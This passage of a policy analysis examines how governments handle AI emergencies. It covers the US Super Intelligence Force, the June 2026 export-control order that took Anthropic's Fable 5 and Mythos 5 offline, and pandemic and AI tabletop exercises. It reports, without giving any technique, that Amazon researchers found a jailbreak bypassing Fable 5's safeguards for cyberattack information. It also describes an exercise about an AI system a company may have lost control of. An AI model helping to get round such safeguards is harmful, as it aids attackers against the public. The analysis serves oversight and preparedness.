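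The Force can set its own agenda, commission studies and call companies to meetings, but on most other questions it can only make recommendations. Under its charter, it is to propose ways of strengthening the federal response under existing authorities, with industry mainly responsible for managing risk, so it cannot write binding rules. The charter, a copy of which Politico obtained, calls for measures to improve the readiness of government and business in fields from finance to farming, and singles out biosecurity and the water supply. It leaves Wiles to decide whether to extend the group or hand its work to an agency, according to N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju*. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* describes the Force as "a group of advisers".

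The members' own agencies and others keep the power to act. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. The Commerce Department runs the voluntary reviews of new models, which it has used for the top models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (Curi, 2026, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*). The published descriptions of the charter name no official who could order several agencies to act in an emergency. If an AI system were spreading through power companies' computers, Clayton could call the right people together, but each would decide under separate laws whether to act.

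The Justice Department announced its own coordinating body, the Super Intelligence Task Force, on November 5. It will sort out overlapping investigations and serve as the department's point of contact with the Force, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). If the task force asks, prosecutors must notify it when they open an AI case and before they bring charges. They may skip this step if the public is in imminent danger or evidence might disappear, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. This exception is a sensible form of pre-delegation.

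Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, noted that the Force has no visible role for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the civilian agency that helps power companies, hospitals and water utilities defend their computers. The Force is supposed to work with the Department of Homeland Security, which contains the agency, so the Force may still consult it through the department. The FDA's commissioner was in much the same position in January 2020.

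### The argument over the Force

Making the administration's case, Kupor told Curi that AI changes so quickly that fixed legislation would soon be obsolete, and that rules written on today's knowledge would have unintended consequences. He also argues that slowing American development would not slow anyone else's. "There is no magical kill switch somewhere", he said in an interview reported in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He wants outside auditors to report to company boards, and he wants the government to be able to check their findings. He argues that firms are already liable under laws such as securities law if they mislead anyone about safety.

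A temporary group close to the president also has practical advantages. This one first met eleven days after the announcement, and no law had to pass. Its members include the heads of bodies that hold real powers, unlike SAGE's. Wiles can settle disputes between them without waiting for a formal process.

Critics doubt that the Super Intelligence Force will lead to anything enforceable. Representative Lori Trahan said it lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it was a public-relations exercise, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* notes that the one-page accord the Force is supposed to carry out creates no enforceable federal requirements. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, objects to putting intelligence and defence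 officials in charge. He thinks this arrangement treats model safety as a matter for secrecy and executive discretion and pushes aside privacy and consumer protection.

The members also disagree with each other. In Curi's account, Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent have quietly encouraged some oversight, while Sacks and Michael are wary of anything that might slow companies down. The camps may be closer than they appear, since Bessent has called AI leaders' warnings about existential risk alarmist and said the labs must accept responsibility, according to Bloomberg's *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*. Still, the sceptics hold two of the jobs that matter most in an emergency, incident response and the study of risks. Under Allison's bargaining model, those parts of the work would probably reflect their doubts.

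A group like this depends on expert staff to tell it what a model can do. The government's testing centre, a small division of the Commerce Department, has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its reports. Its $10 million annual budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials quoted in the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) said the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Being nearer to the president could lead politicians to tone down the centre's findings, as critics fear, but it could also bring influence and money, as others think. The SAGE case suggests that closeness helps only if scientists feel free to raise options that politicians have not asked about.

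By December 5 the Force had used 51 of its 120 days. It discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to a White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. On November 12 members discussed how to encourage banks, energy firms and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, and Michael described progress on incident-reporting standards. Days later the administration had still not announced any mandatory reporting. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* noted that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, which could bring more pressure for rules.

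The most concrete results came on December 3, when officials met six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. They will have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027, and "will aim to" have independent board committees meet by the same date to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These dates make it easier to check whether the companies have kept their promises, but January 31 is only twelve days before the Force's term ends. Unless Wiles extends the term, there will be little time to judge the results or respond to a company that has missed those deadlines.

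The outages of November 2026 were a small test of who speaks for the government, and three senior officials, including Clayton, each gave their own judgement about the cause. The FAA could deal with its own failure because it had clear authority over its airspace, but no single regulator would have similar authority over an AI system that affected several industries at once.

### Britain and China

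Britain has a more settled arrangement for expertise. Its AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has tested leading models since 2023 and employs a large technical staff. The institute advises but cannot give companies orders. In an emergency, the science department would probably lead at first, with the Cabinet Office taking over if the damage spread across society. A similar arrangement failed in 2020, and whether this one works better will depend on how early the centre of government steps in. The science department would also need help from the ministries responsible for hospitals, power stations and the police.

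China has concentrated more power in one agency. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates public AI services and also serves as the office of a Communist Party commission that Xi Jinping heads, so its instructions carry the Party's authority. But six other government bodies joined it in issuing the 2023 rules on generative AI, and the country's emergency plans, which now mention AI, assign responsibilities to many ministries.

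Clear leadership does not guarantee quick action. In late January 2020 Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, said on state television that a local government could release information about the outbreak only after it had authorisation. Wuhan's officials knew who was in charge, and they waited for permission. A central leader can settle a dispute between agencies only after someone has told him there is a problem.

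When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to open a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for AI incidents, IANS reported. Such a channel needs an office at each end that is staffed at all hours and can reach people with the power to act. The natural candidate on the American side is a task force whose term ends in February.

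## Acting quickly under a law written for another purpose: the June 2026 AI order

In June 2026, nearly four months before the Super Intelligence Force existed, the Trump administration decided that two AI models had to come off the market immediately. No law explicitly gave any official the power to recall an AI model, and Congress would have needed months to pass one. Officials in that position try to stretch a power they already hold, much as Allison's routines model predicts. The administration chose a type of letter that the Commerce Department normally uses to stop companies from selling chips and chip-making equipment to certain buyers in China.

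Using an existing power is faster than passing a new law, but the conditions written for its original purpose still apply. The FDA's emergency rules, for example, delayed hospital laboratories' coronavirus tests.

### A release with no procedure to follow

Anthropic announced a model called Mythos in April 2026 but held it back from general release because it was so good at hacking. It gave the model to 12 companies that run important American systems, and then to about 40 more, so that they could fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government approved a later list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and that Anthropic then added about 50 others. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China.

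Relations between the government and Anthropic were already bad. In February, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and the Defense Department labelled it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. According to *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a Congressional Research Service brief (Harris and Cho, 2026), one court permanently blocked a key designation and an appeals court upheld another.

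On June 2 Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the NSA would decide which models qualified, using a classified test of hacking ability. Trump specified that this part of the order did not authorise mandatory licensing of model releases.

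The 60 days ran until August 1. Anthropic released its next two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9, when the framework did not yet exist. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive work.

The government had seen Fable 5 before its release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private groups together spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. None found a "universal jailbreak", a single technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

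Accounts differ on what the government concluded from this testing. Anthropic says it received explicit approval to release the model, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company makes the weaker claim that officials knew of the plan and did not object. Administration officials say Anthropic failed to "honor" the executive order. But the order told agencies to design a framework and did not yet ask anything of developers, so it is hard to see what the company could have violated beyond its spirit. Nobody has published a written approval or refusal.

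### From a phone call to a shutdown

| Date (Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive warns the Treasury secretary |
| June 12, 1 p.m. | An official gives Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, by the company's account |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's letter |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Both models are offline worldwide |
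| June 26 | Commerce lets more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores access |

Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, had been testing Fable 5, and its researchers reported a way around the safeguards that gave access to information useful in a cyberattack. Amazon told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Herrera and Nolan's sources say he also stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

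The warning arrived much faster than OpenAI's notice to Australia, but Jassy already had a call scheduled with the White House. A researcher at a small security firm who made the same finding might have had to send it to a public mailbox.

Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports, citing an unnamed US official, that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on June 12 "at the direction of President Trump". The NSA had been pressing for emergency export controls on Anthropic even before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Allison argues that deadlines favour people with a firm proposal, which may explain why officials used export law.

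Accounts differ on how much notice Anthropic received. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A source at the company said that it first heard in a 1 p.m. call, which gave it a 90-minute deadline and no details beyond a "national security threat". The letter came at 5:21 p.m., nearly three hours after the deadline. The company therefore had at most a working day, and possibly four hours and 21 minutes, between the first contact and a binding order.

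In the letter, Lutnick told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, wherever that person was. News Times (2026), carrying a Bloomberg report, quotes the main sentence. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. Amodei called Lutnick back to point out this effect, and Lutnick replied that it was the goal.

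### Why there was no interagency review

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), answered questions about the letter at a House hearing in July. He said the decision had not gone through an interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences. Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for certain exports, and Kessler said BIS does not "necessarily" put such letters through the same process.

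This is a fair account of ordinary practice, since BIS uses is-informed letters precisely to avoid delay, but it may not cover everything Lutnick relied on. He also invoked a power over emerging technologies, and four members of Congress, two from each party, believe that using it requires consulting other agencies and notifying the public. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked Lutnick whether he had done so.

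Kessler's answer also leaves open how much informal consultation took place. The Treasury, the White House and the NSA all had views on Anthropic's models before the letter went out, so several agencies probably had some say. But they skipped the formal step in which each agency must state its opinion in writing or have it recorded.

Kessler said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on Jassy's warning. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said. Asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he said it was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the small testing centre elsewhere in the department. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests "once it became apparent that the issue needed to be addressed". Neither said when the tests took place, so they could have come before or after the letter.

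### How the models came back

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. When they resumed, the company argued that it had already solved the problem and was only fine-tuning, but CAISI and the NSA judged the first changes inadequate and asked for more. Officials from the Treasury, the White House science office and the national cyber director's office also took part. One source told Axios that the government had involved far more agencies than it normally would for a single technical issue.

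Lutnick made the first concession on June 26, in a letter stating that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the number of partners at more than 100. The letter also allowed Anthropic's foreign employees to work on Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed blocked, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Four days later he lifted the controls on both models.

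Two things had changed by then. The first was a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that it blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong, which is odd because the government had just treated the old ones as a national security problem. CAISI has not published its own account.

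The other change was that Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, to set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and to work on a common industry standard. Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for the severity of a jailbreak, something officials did not have on June 12. The draft scores how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how hard it is to find.

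The technical change may have done little to make anyone safer. Anthropic tested whether other models could reproduce the findings in Amazon's report. Three less capable models found the same flaws, and at least eight, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. If that is right, attackers could still get the same help from other models after the gap in Fable 5 was closed. Anthropic had a large financial interest in this result. But Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, also thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents.

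### Why export law fitted poorly

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict the sale or transfer of sensitive goods, software and technical information to foreigners. The law treats some transfers inside the United States as "deemed exports", so an American engineer who explains a controlled technology to a Chinese colleague in California has, under the law, exported it to China.

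Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. The first is the Act's power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The second is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

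Neither ground fits a model that people use over the internet. The regulations cover things that move from one party to another, but Fable 5's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, stayed on servers while customers sent questions and got answers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that members thought existing law did not cover it.

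The regulations also define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick did not name that item. The military-intelligence rule covers only particular countries, but the letter applied to Canadian civilians as well as Russian officers.

The order's worst mismatch was with the danger itself, since an American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, it could have complied fully with the letter and left Fable 5 running, with the bypass, for every American. The order worked as a recall only because the company had no narrower way to comply. It also locked out foreign engineers at Anthropic who might have helped with the repair. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called this side effect potentially counterproductive. Commerce took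 two weeks to exempt these engineers, and then only for Mythos 5.

### The government's case

Officials say a company that both sides trusted had warned them about a model whose own maker had called its hacking skills dangerous. David Sacks said that they asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that he refused. Fortune (2026) reports that they then imposed the controls reluctantly, and that senior officials described them to Politico as a last resort. In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. An administration official told Axios that the order named one company because no other model had reached the level of Mythos.

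Hoefer (2026), an outside commentator, makes a better argument than any of these in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*. He observes that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, so a government trying to prevent irreversible harm may reasonably refuse to wait for certainty. It can restrict a model only if the model gives attackers something they cannot get elsewhere, or it can restrict any model with a sensitive ability. The first rule is fairer to companies but requires detailed, current knowledge of every other model in the world. The second is easier to apply quickly.

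Officials may have had another motive. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that they feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. Hoefer notes that this account has a single source and that Anthropic says nobody raised the matter with it.

### The company's case

Anthropic called the bypass narrow and the flaws it exposed minor and already known. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence and that the letter contained no specifics. It also argued that nobody can yet build a model that resists every jailbreak, so if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no company could release anything. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the controls.

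Anthropic complained that the decision had followed no statutory, transparent process, but it did not object to the power itself. Days before the letter, Amodei had published an essay arguing that government should be able to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against favouritism.

The weakness in Anthropic's case is that the company was judging the safety of its own product, with a great deal of money at stake, on the day it heard the complaint. The dispute over whether Amodei "refused" may also be smaller than it seems. If a chief executive explains at length why a flaw is minor to officials who want it gone by half past two, they will think he is refusing. Anthropic produced a fix within weeks, so one was possible, though it meant annoying some customers.

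Some people suspected the order was revenge for the Pentagon dispute. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged that suspicion by celebrating the order as proof that he had been right to throw the company out. Sacks denied any connection. The warning came from one of Anthropic's largest investors, and Commerce lifted the controls as soon as the agencies were satisfied. Neither fact fits simple revenge, but hostility could still have made officials quicker to disbelieve the company.

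### What independent lawyers made of it

None of the lawyers who published an opinion thought the legal basis was solid, but they disagreed about how weak it was. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote three days after the order and had to guess at its legal grounds. He found the framework "at least facially plausible" but doubted that it could justify cutting off every foreign user unless Anthropic's filters really had failed. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) described the is-informed letter as a familiar tool used with unprecedented breadth. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" and might also raise free-speech problems, because courts have treated published code as speech.

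Mayer Brown's analysis deserves the most weight because it works from the grounds Lutnick cited. The firm accepts that the public record gave some factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence, but it finds no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds, or for treating access to a model as an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but Commerce has withdrawn it, so a court may never decide the question.

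The order has affected other companies anyway. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and it waited until July 8 for clearance to release it widely. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing and contradicts the executive order. Strictly, it does not contradict the text, because Trump wrote only that his order did not authorise licensing, and he left agencies' existing legal powers untouched. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary path. The framework is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell what that path requires.

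### How fast was it?

The shutdown came little more than a day after Jassy's warning, whereas the FDA's decision on the faulty test kits took two weeks. The government moved quickly because the warning passed through few people, and the president and one cabinet secretary could authorise the order without anyone else's signature. Anthropic then carried it out in under five hours.

One letter stopped the models, but bringing Fable 5 back took 18 days and the agreement of several agency heads. Hawaii's missile alert was also easier to send than to correct. Much of the delay in June 2026 came from doing work that had been skipped before the order. Officials and engineers spent those weeks establishing what the bypass could do and how good a safeguard had to be, a standard nobody had written down in advance.

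The faster a government can check and reverse a decision, the less evidence it should need before acting. Suppose that ignoring a real threat would do 99 times as much damage as a day without the models. If officials can resolve a false alarm in a day, the threshold F / (F + M) is 1 percent, as in the first section. If a false alarm lasts 18 days, F is 18 times as large and the threshold rises to 18 / 117, or about 15 percent. Only the 18 days is a real figure, but a longer false alarm raises the threshold whatever the other figures are.

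The order also harmed security. The reported bypass concerned Fable 5's safeguards, but Mythos 5 went offline too, and the organisations using it to find and repair flaws lost it for two weeks. European officials complained to Semafor about depending on decisions in Washington. An analyst at Deutsche Bank warned that lasting restrictions would be bad news for American technology firms, according to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026). Amazon's staff joked that their company had "snitched", and the next firm to find a flaw in a partner's model may hesitate to tell a minister.

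The public record does not settle whether the decision was right. If attackers were about to use the bypass for something that other models could not do, a day was barely fast enough, and 18 days offline were justified. If Anthropic's tests are right, the government recalled a product used by hundreds of millions of people over a weakness that rival products also had. Reporters have seen copies of Lutnick's letters, but the government has published neither the June 12 letter nor its own test results.

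The four members of Congress asked Lutnick twelve questions, including which evaluations lay behind the decision, who prepared them, and when anyone first told Anthropic about the concern. The dates matter most because they would show whether officials judged the warning before shutting the models down. If CAISI tested the bypass before 5:21 p.m. on June 12, they did so very quickly.

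## Exercises and decisions agreed in advance

Officials could have settled in May 2026 much of what they argued about in June. Governments can prepare by rehearsing an emergency to see where the response breaks down, and by deciding beforehand who will do what if a stated condition is met. Health and defence agencies have done both for decades, but both are new for AI.

### How an exercise works

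In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through an invented crisis, playing their own roles or somebody else's. The organisers present the first stage of a scenario, let the participants argue over a response, and then introduce developments that make the crisis worse. Observers write down where people disagree, what they ask for that does not exist, and which plans nobody has read. The organisers then write an after-action report listing what went well and what needs fixing.

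Larger exercises test phones and procedures as well as judgement. In a command post exercise, people stay at their usual desks and call and email each other in real time. In a functional exercise, agencies run their emergency centres, sometimes for days, without moving real patients or supplies.

An exercise can quickly reveal that a plan is missing, that two offices both think they are in charge, or that nobody answers a particular phone number. It is a poor guide to anything that depends on fear, exhaustion or public behaviour. Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020), the report on a 2016 British flu exercise, says that participants relied on "unsubstantiated assumptions" about how people would react, perhaps partly because the exercise had no rolling news coverage. A small exercise can also make an agency look better staffed than it is. Public Health England's managers covered the local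 meetings in that exercise because only eight areas took part, and one participant warned that the agency could not do the same in a real pandemic.

### Crimson Contagion

FEMA leads the federal response to most American disasters. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) concluded from the 2009 flu pandemic and the Ebola and Zika outbreaks that the country was less ready for emergencies in which another agency leads. HHS therefore ran a series of exercises in 2019, starting with a tabletop exercise for its own staff in January and another with Chicago and Illinois in April.

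The main exercise, Crimson Contagion, ran from August 13 to 16. In the scenario, a new strain of bird flu spread from person to person around the world and across the United States. Nineteen federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals and more than 100 private organisations took part. The table compares some findings from HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) with events the following spring.

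| Finding in August 2019 | What happened in 2020 |
|---|---|
| HHS was supposed to lead but had no way to assign tasks to other departments | The lead passed from the health secretary to the vice president and then to FEMA within seven weeks |
| National plans did not describe how the government would organise itself under HHS | Agencies wrote this into an adapted plan, which they issued on March 13 |
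| The country could neither make nor import enough masks, drugs and other supplies | Officials competed for scarce supplies |
| HHS would need more than $10 billion at once | Congress approved about $8 billion on March 5 |

The exercise was a good but imperfect forecast. HHS expected that FEMA's disaster fund would probably be unavailable because the law did not define a flu pandemic as a major disaster. In 2020 President Trump approved major disaster declarations for every state, which opened the fund. The report's key findings also omit the question of who may run a diagnostic test, which caused the most delay that February.

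HHS's preparedness chief signed the report on December 9, 2019, nearly four months after the exercise. The CDC learned of the outbreak in China on December 30, according to the Senate Homeland Security Committee (2022). GAO's *Biodefense* (2021) records that HHS and FEMA officials later said they had not been able to fix the problems before they had to respond to the pandemic. Three weeks was too short to rewrite national plans, but work could have started in the four months before the report was signed, because participants already knew in August that nobody could say how HHS would lead.

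### Exercise Cygnus

Britain's Exercise Cygnus ran from October 18 to 20, 2016, with more than 950 people from 13 government departments, the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, the health service, local emergency planners and six prisons. The scenario began in week seven of a flu pandemic that could affect half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 deaths. Ministers and officials held four simulated COBR meetings, and participants arranged all other meetings themselves.

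Public Health England concluded that the command structure was sound but that Britain's plans and capacity could not cope with a severe pandemic. No document gave an overview of the response, and some plans relied on organisations that no longer existed. Hospitals intended to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local officials doubted social care could take them.

The exercise produced 22 detailed lessons. By the government's own count in June 2020, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), eight were fully addressed, six were partly addressed and eight were still in progress. The unfinished work included plans for a surge of patients in hospitals and social care. English hospitals discharged about 25,000 people to care homes in the month from March 17, 2020, according to the National Audit Office. The government did not require all such patients to be tested for the virus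 first until the end of that period.

Much of the delay came from planning for another emergency. From 2018 the government moved staff to Operation Yellowhammer, its preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. According to Reed's *Report could highlight the impact of Brexit on pandemic*, the board in charge of the pandemic work did not meet in the year before November 2019, and the health department slowed, paused or stopped almost 20 strands of pandemic planning. Ministers told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that Yellowhammer had also helped, because the government had recruited some 15,000 extra staff who could move to the pandemic. The Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) accepts that there were some benefits but concludes that the board would have missed its 2018 deadline anyway. It also finds that at least 32 emergencies since 2009 had pulled Cabinet Office staff away from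 other work.

Secrecy removed another source of pressure. According to Peters, in *Lloyd*, the Inquiry heard that Whitehall had withheld the lessons from local government, although councils arrange social care. The government did not publish the report until autumn 2020.

However, finishing all 22 lessons would not have prepared Britain for COVID-19. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Annex A* (2020) acknowledges that the organisers did not design Cygnus to consider other kinds of pandemic or ways of preventing widespread transmission. The exercise started in week seven, so it left out the early weeks, when ministers in 2020 had to decide whether to test, trace and isolate. Other exercises did cover this. Scottish officials rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, in 2016, and the need for mass quarantine came up more than once in that period. The health department began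 to study how East Asian countries carried out mass quarantine, but shelved the work in a "workload prioritisation exercise".

### Do exercises improve the real response?

GAO identified 74 exercises between 2009 and 2019 in which federal agencies rehearsed a biological emergency together. It analyzed 19 after-action reports, 11 from exercises and eight from real outbreaks, and found 155 problems that involved more than one department. Of these, 106 concerned coordination or information sharing. They appeared throughout the decade, and officials described similar problems in the first months of COVID-19.

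This record is only weak evidence that exercises achieve little. After-action reports exist to list faults, so they will always contain some, and GAO did not check which individual faults agencies had since repaired. Nobody knows how the response would have gone without the exercises. GAO interviewed officials in ten states, some of which had taken part in Crimson Contagion, but comparing so few states would reveal little.

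There seems to be no published study showing whether agencies that rehearsed performed better in a later emergency than similar agencies that had not. The available records would make such a study difficult. GAO could get detailed information on only 42 of the 74 exercises, and for some of the others nobody had written a report. The US National Academies note that there is no standard way to review a response, and that worries about liability discourage frank reviews. FEMA must hold a national exercise at least every two years but does not release the results, according to the political news service Legis1's summary of a Congressional Research Service report. HHS and the Energy Department also run large exercises, which they are not required to coordinate with FEMA's.

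A better test would not be hard to design. A country that tracks the 7-1-7 target could choose half its districts at random for an annual exercise, then compare how long the two groups take to detect and report outbreaks over the next few years. This would measure how well districts handle ordinary outbreaks, which are less severe than a catastrophe.

The best evidence so far comes from a few cases in which an exercise produced something ready to use. After Cygnus, officials drafted emergency legislation for a pandemic, and the draft became the basis of the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed within a week in March 2020. The health department also held "sleeping contracts" with researchers for work such as rapid telephone surveys during a flu pandemic, and officials reviewed these after the exercise, according to evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). Lessons that called for better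 understanding or further consideration mostly led to more meetings.

Exercises can also do harm by making people think the work is done. After Cygnus, the government told the House of Lords, in a written answer available on Parallel Parliament, that learning from exercises had ensured that Britain "remains well prepared for infectious disease outbreaks". In November 2020, five months after the tally of unfinished lessons, the health department still said publicly that it had "taken forward" action on all 22 lessons. The Inquiry complained of jargon and euphemism that hid unfinished tasks, and found that writing reports had become an end in itself. Cygnus Reports, a campaign that pressed for the release of the documents, makes a similar criticism, though it credits participants with spotting many of the right problems. For instance, an exercise on doctors' surgeries about a year before the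 pandemic recommended remote consultations.

To make neglect visible, the Inquiry recommends a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, with outside experts to challenge the planning. Governments would publish a report within three months of each exercise and an action plan within six months, naming the body responsible for each step. If these deadlines had applied to Cygnus, the public would have had a list of tasks and responsible bodies by April 2017. Britain held a national pandemic exercise, Pegasus, in the autumn of 2025.

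### Rehearsing an AI emergency

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that RAND Europe developed with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet. In the first half, criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for cyberattacks on a huge scale. The government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer. In the second half, a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download, so restricting FlowGPT's developer would no longer have stopped the attacks.

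All three groups had much the same difficulties. They argued over when a rising number of attacks becomes a national crisis, which used up time they needed to respond. They were wary of acting against a company that the state had promoted, because this meant admitting a failure and damaging a strategic asset. They could not test the model themselves, so they depended on the developer's account of its risks. They also disagreed about whether to share intelligence only with close allies or more widely, even with adversaries. Afterwards the officials asked for thresholds agreed in advance, independent testing, and a set procedure for companies to pass information to the government.

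These are the opinions of about 50 people who faced one scenario, and the organisers had written the conflict of interest into it. Real governments may also have the reverse problem. In June 2026 American officials were already in a dispute with Anthropic and showed no reluctance to act.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an earlier exercise, held at a Washington symposium in April 2025, in which participants played the CIA, the State Department, China and others. They received ambiguous intelligence about an AI company that might have lost control of a system, followed by signs of foreign interference and of a Chinese breakthrough. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for such a situation, and doubted that anyone could write a comprehensive one. The institute published no measurements, and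 people who attend such a symposium are not representative of officials.

The American cyber agency CISA held two tabletop exercises with AI companies and other governments. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* explains that companies tested a draft playbook for sharing information about AI security incidents in the second exercise. CISA published the playbook in January 2025, so the series at least produced a document that people can follow. But CISA has no visible role in the Super Intelligence Force.

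Few countries are much further along. The World Internet Conference, an international body based in China, assessed 24 countries from public information in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). It found that fewer than 30 percent had stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses, and it identified particular gaps in emergency response and cross-border exercises. Countries may have secret plans that such a survey would miss.

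### A named lead and standing contacts

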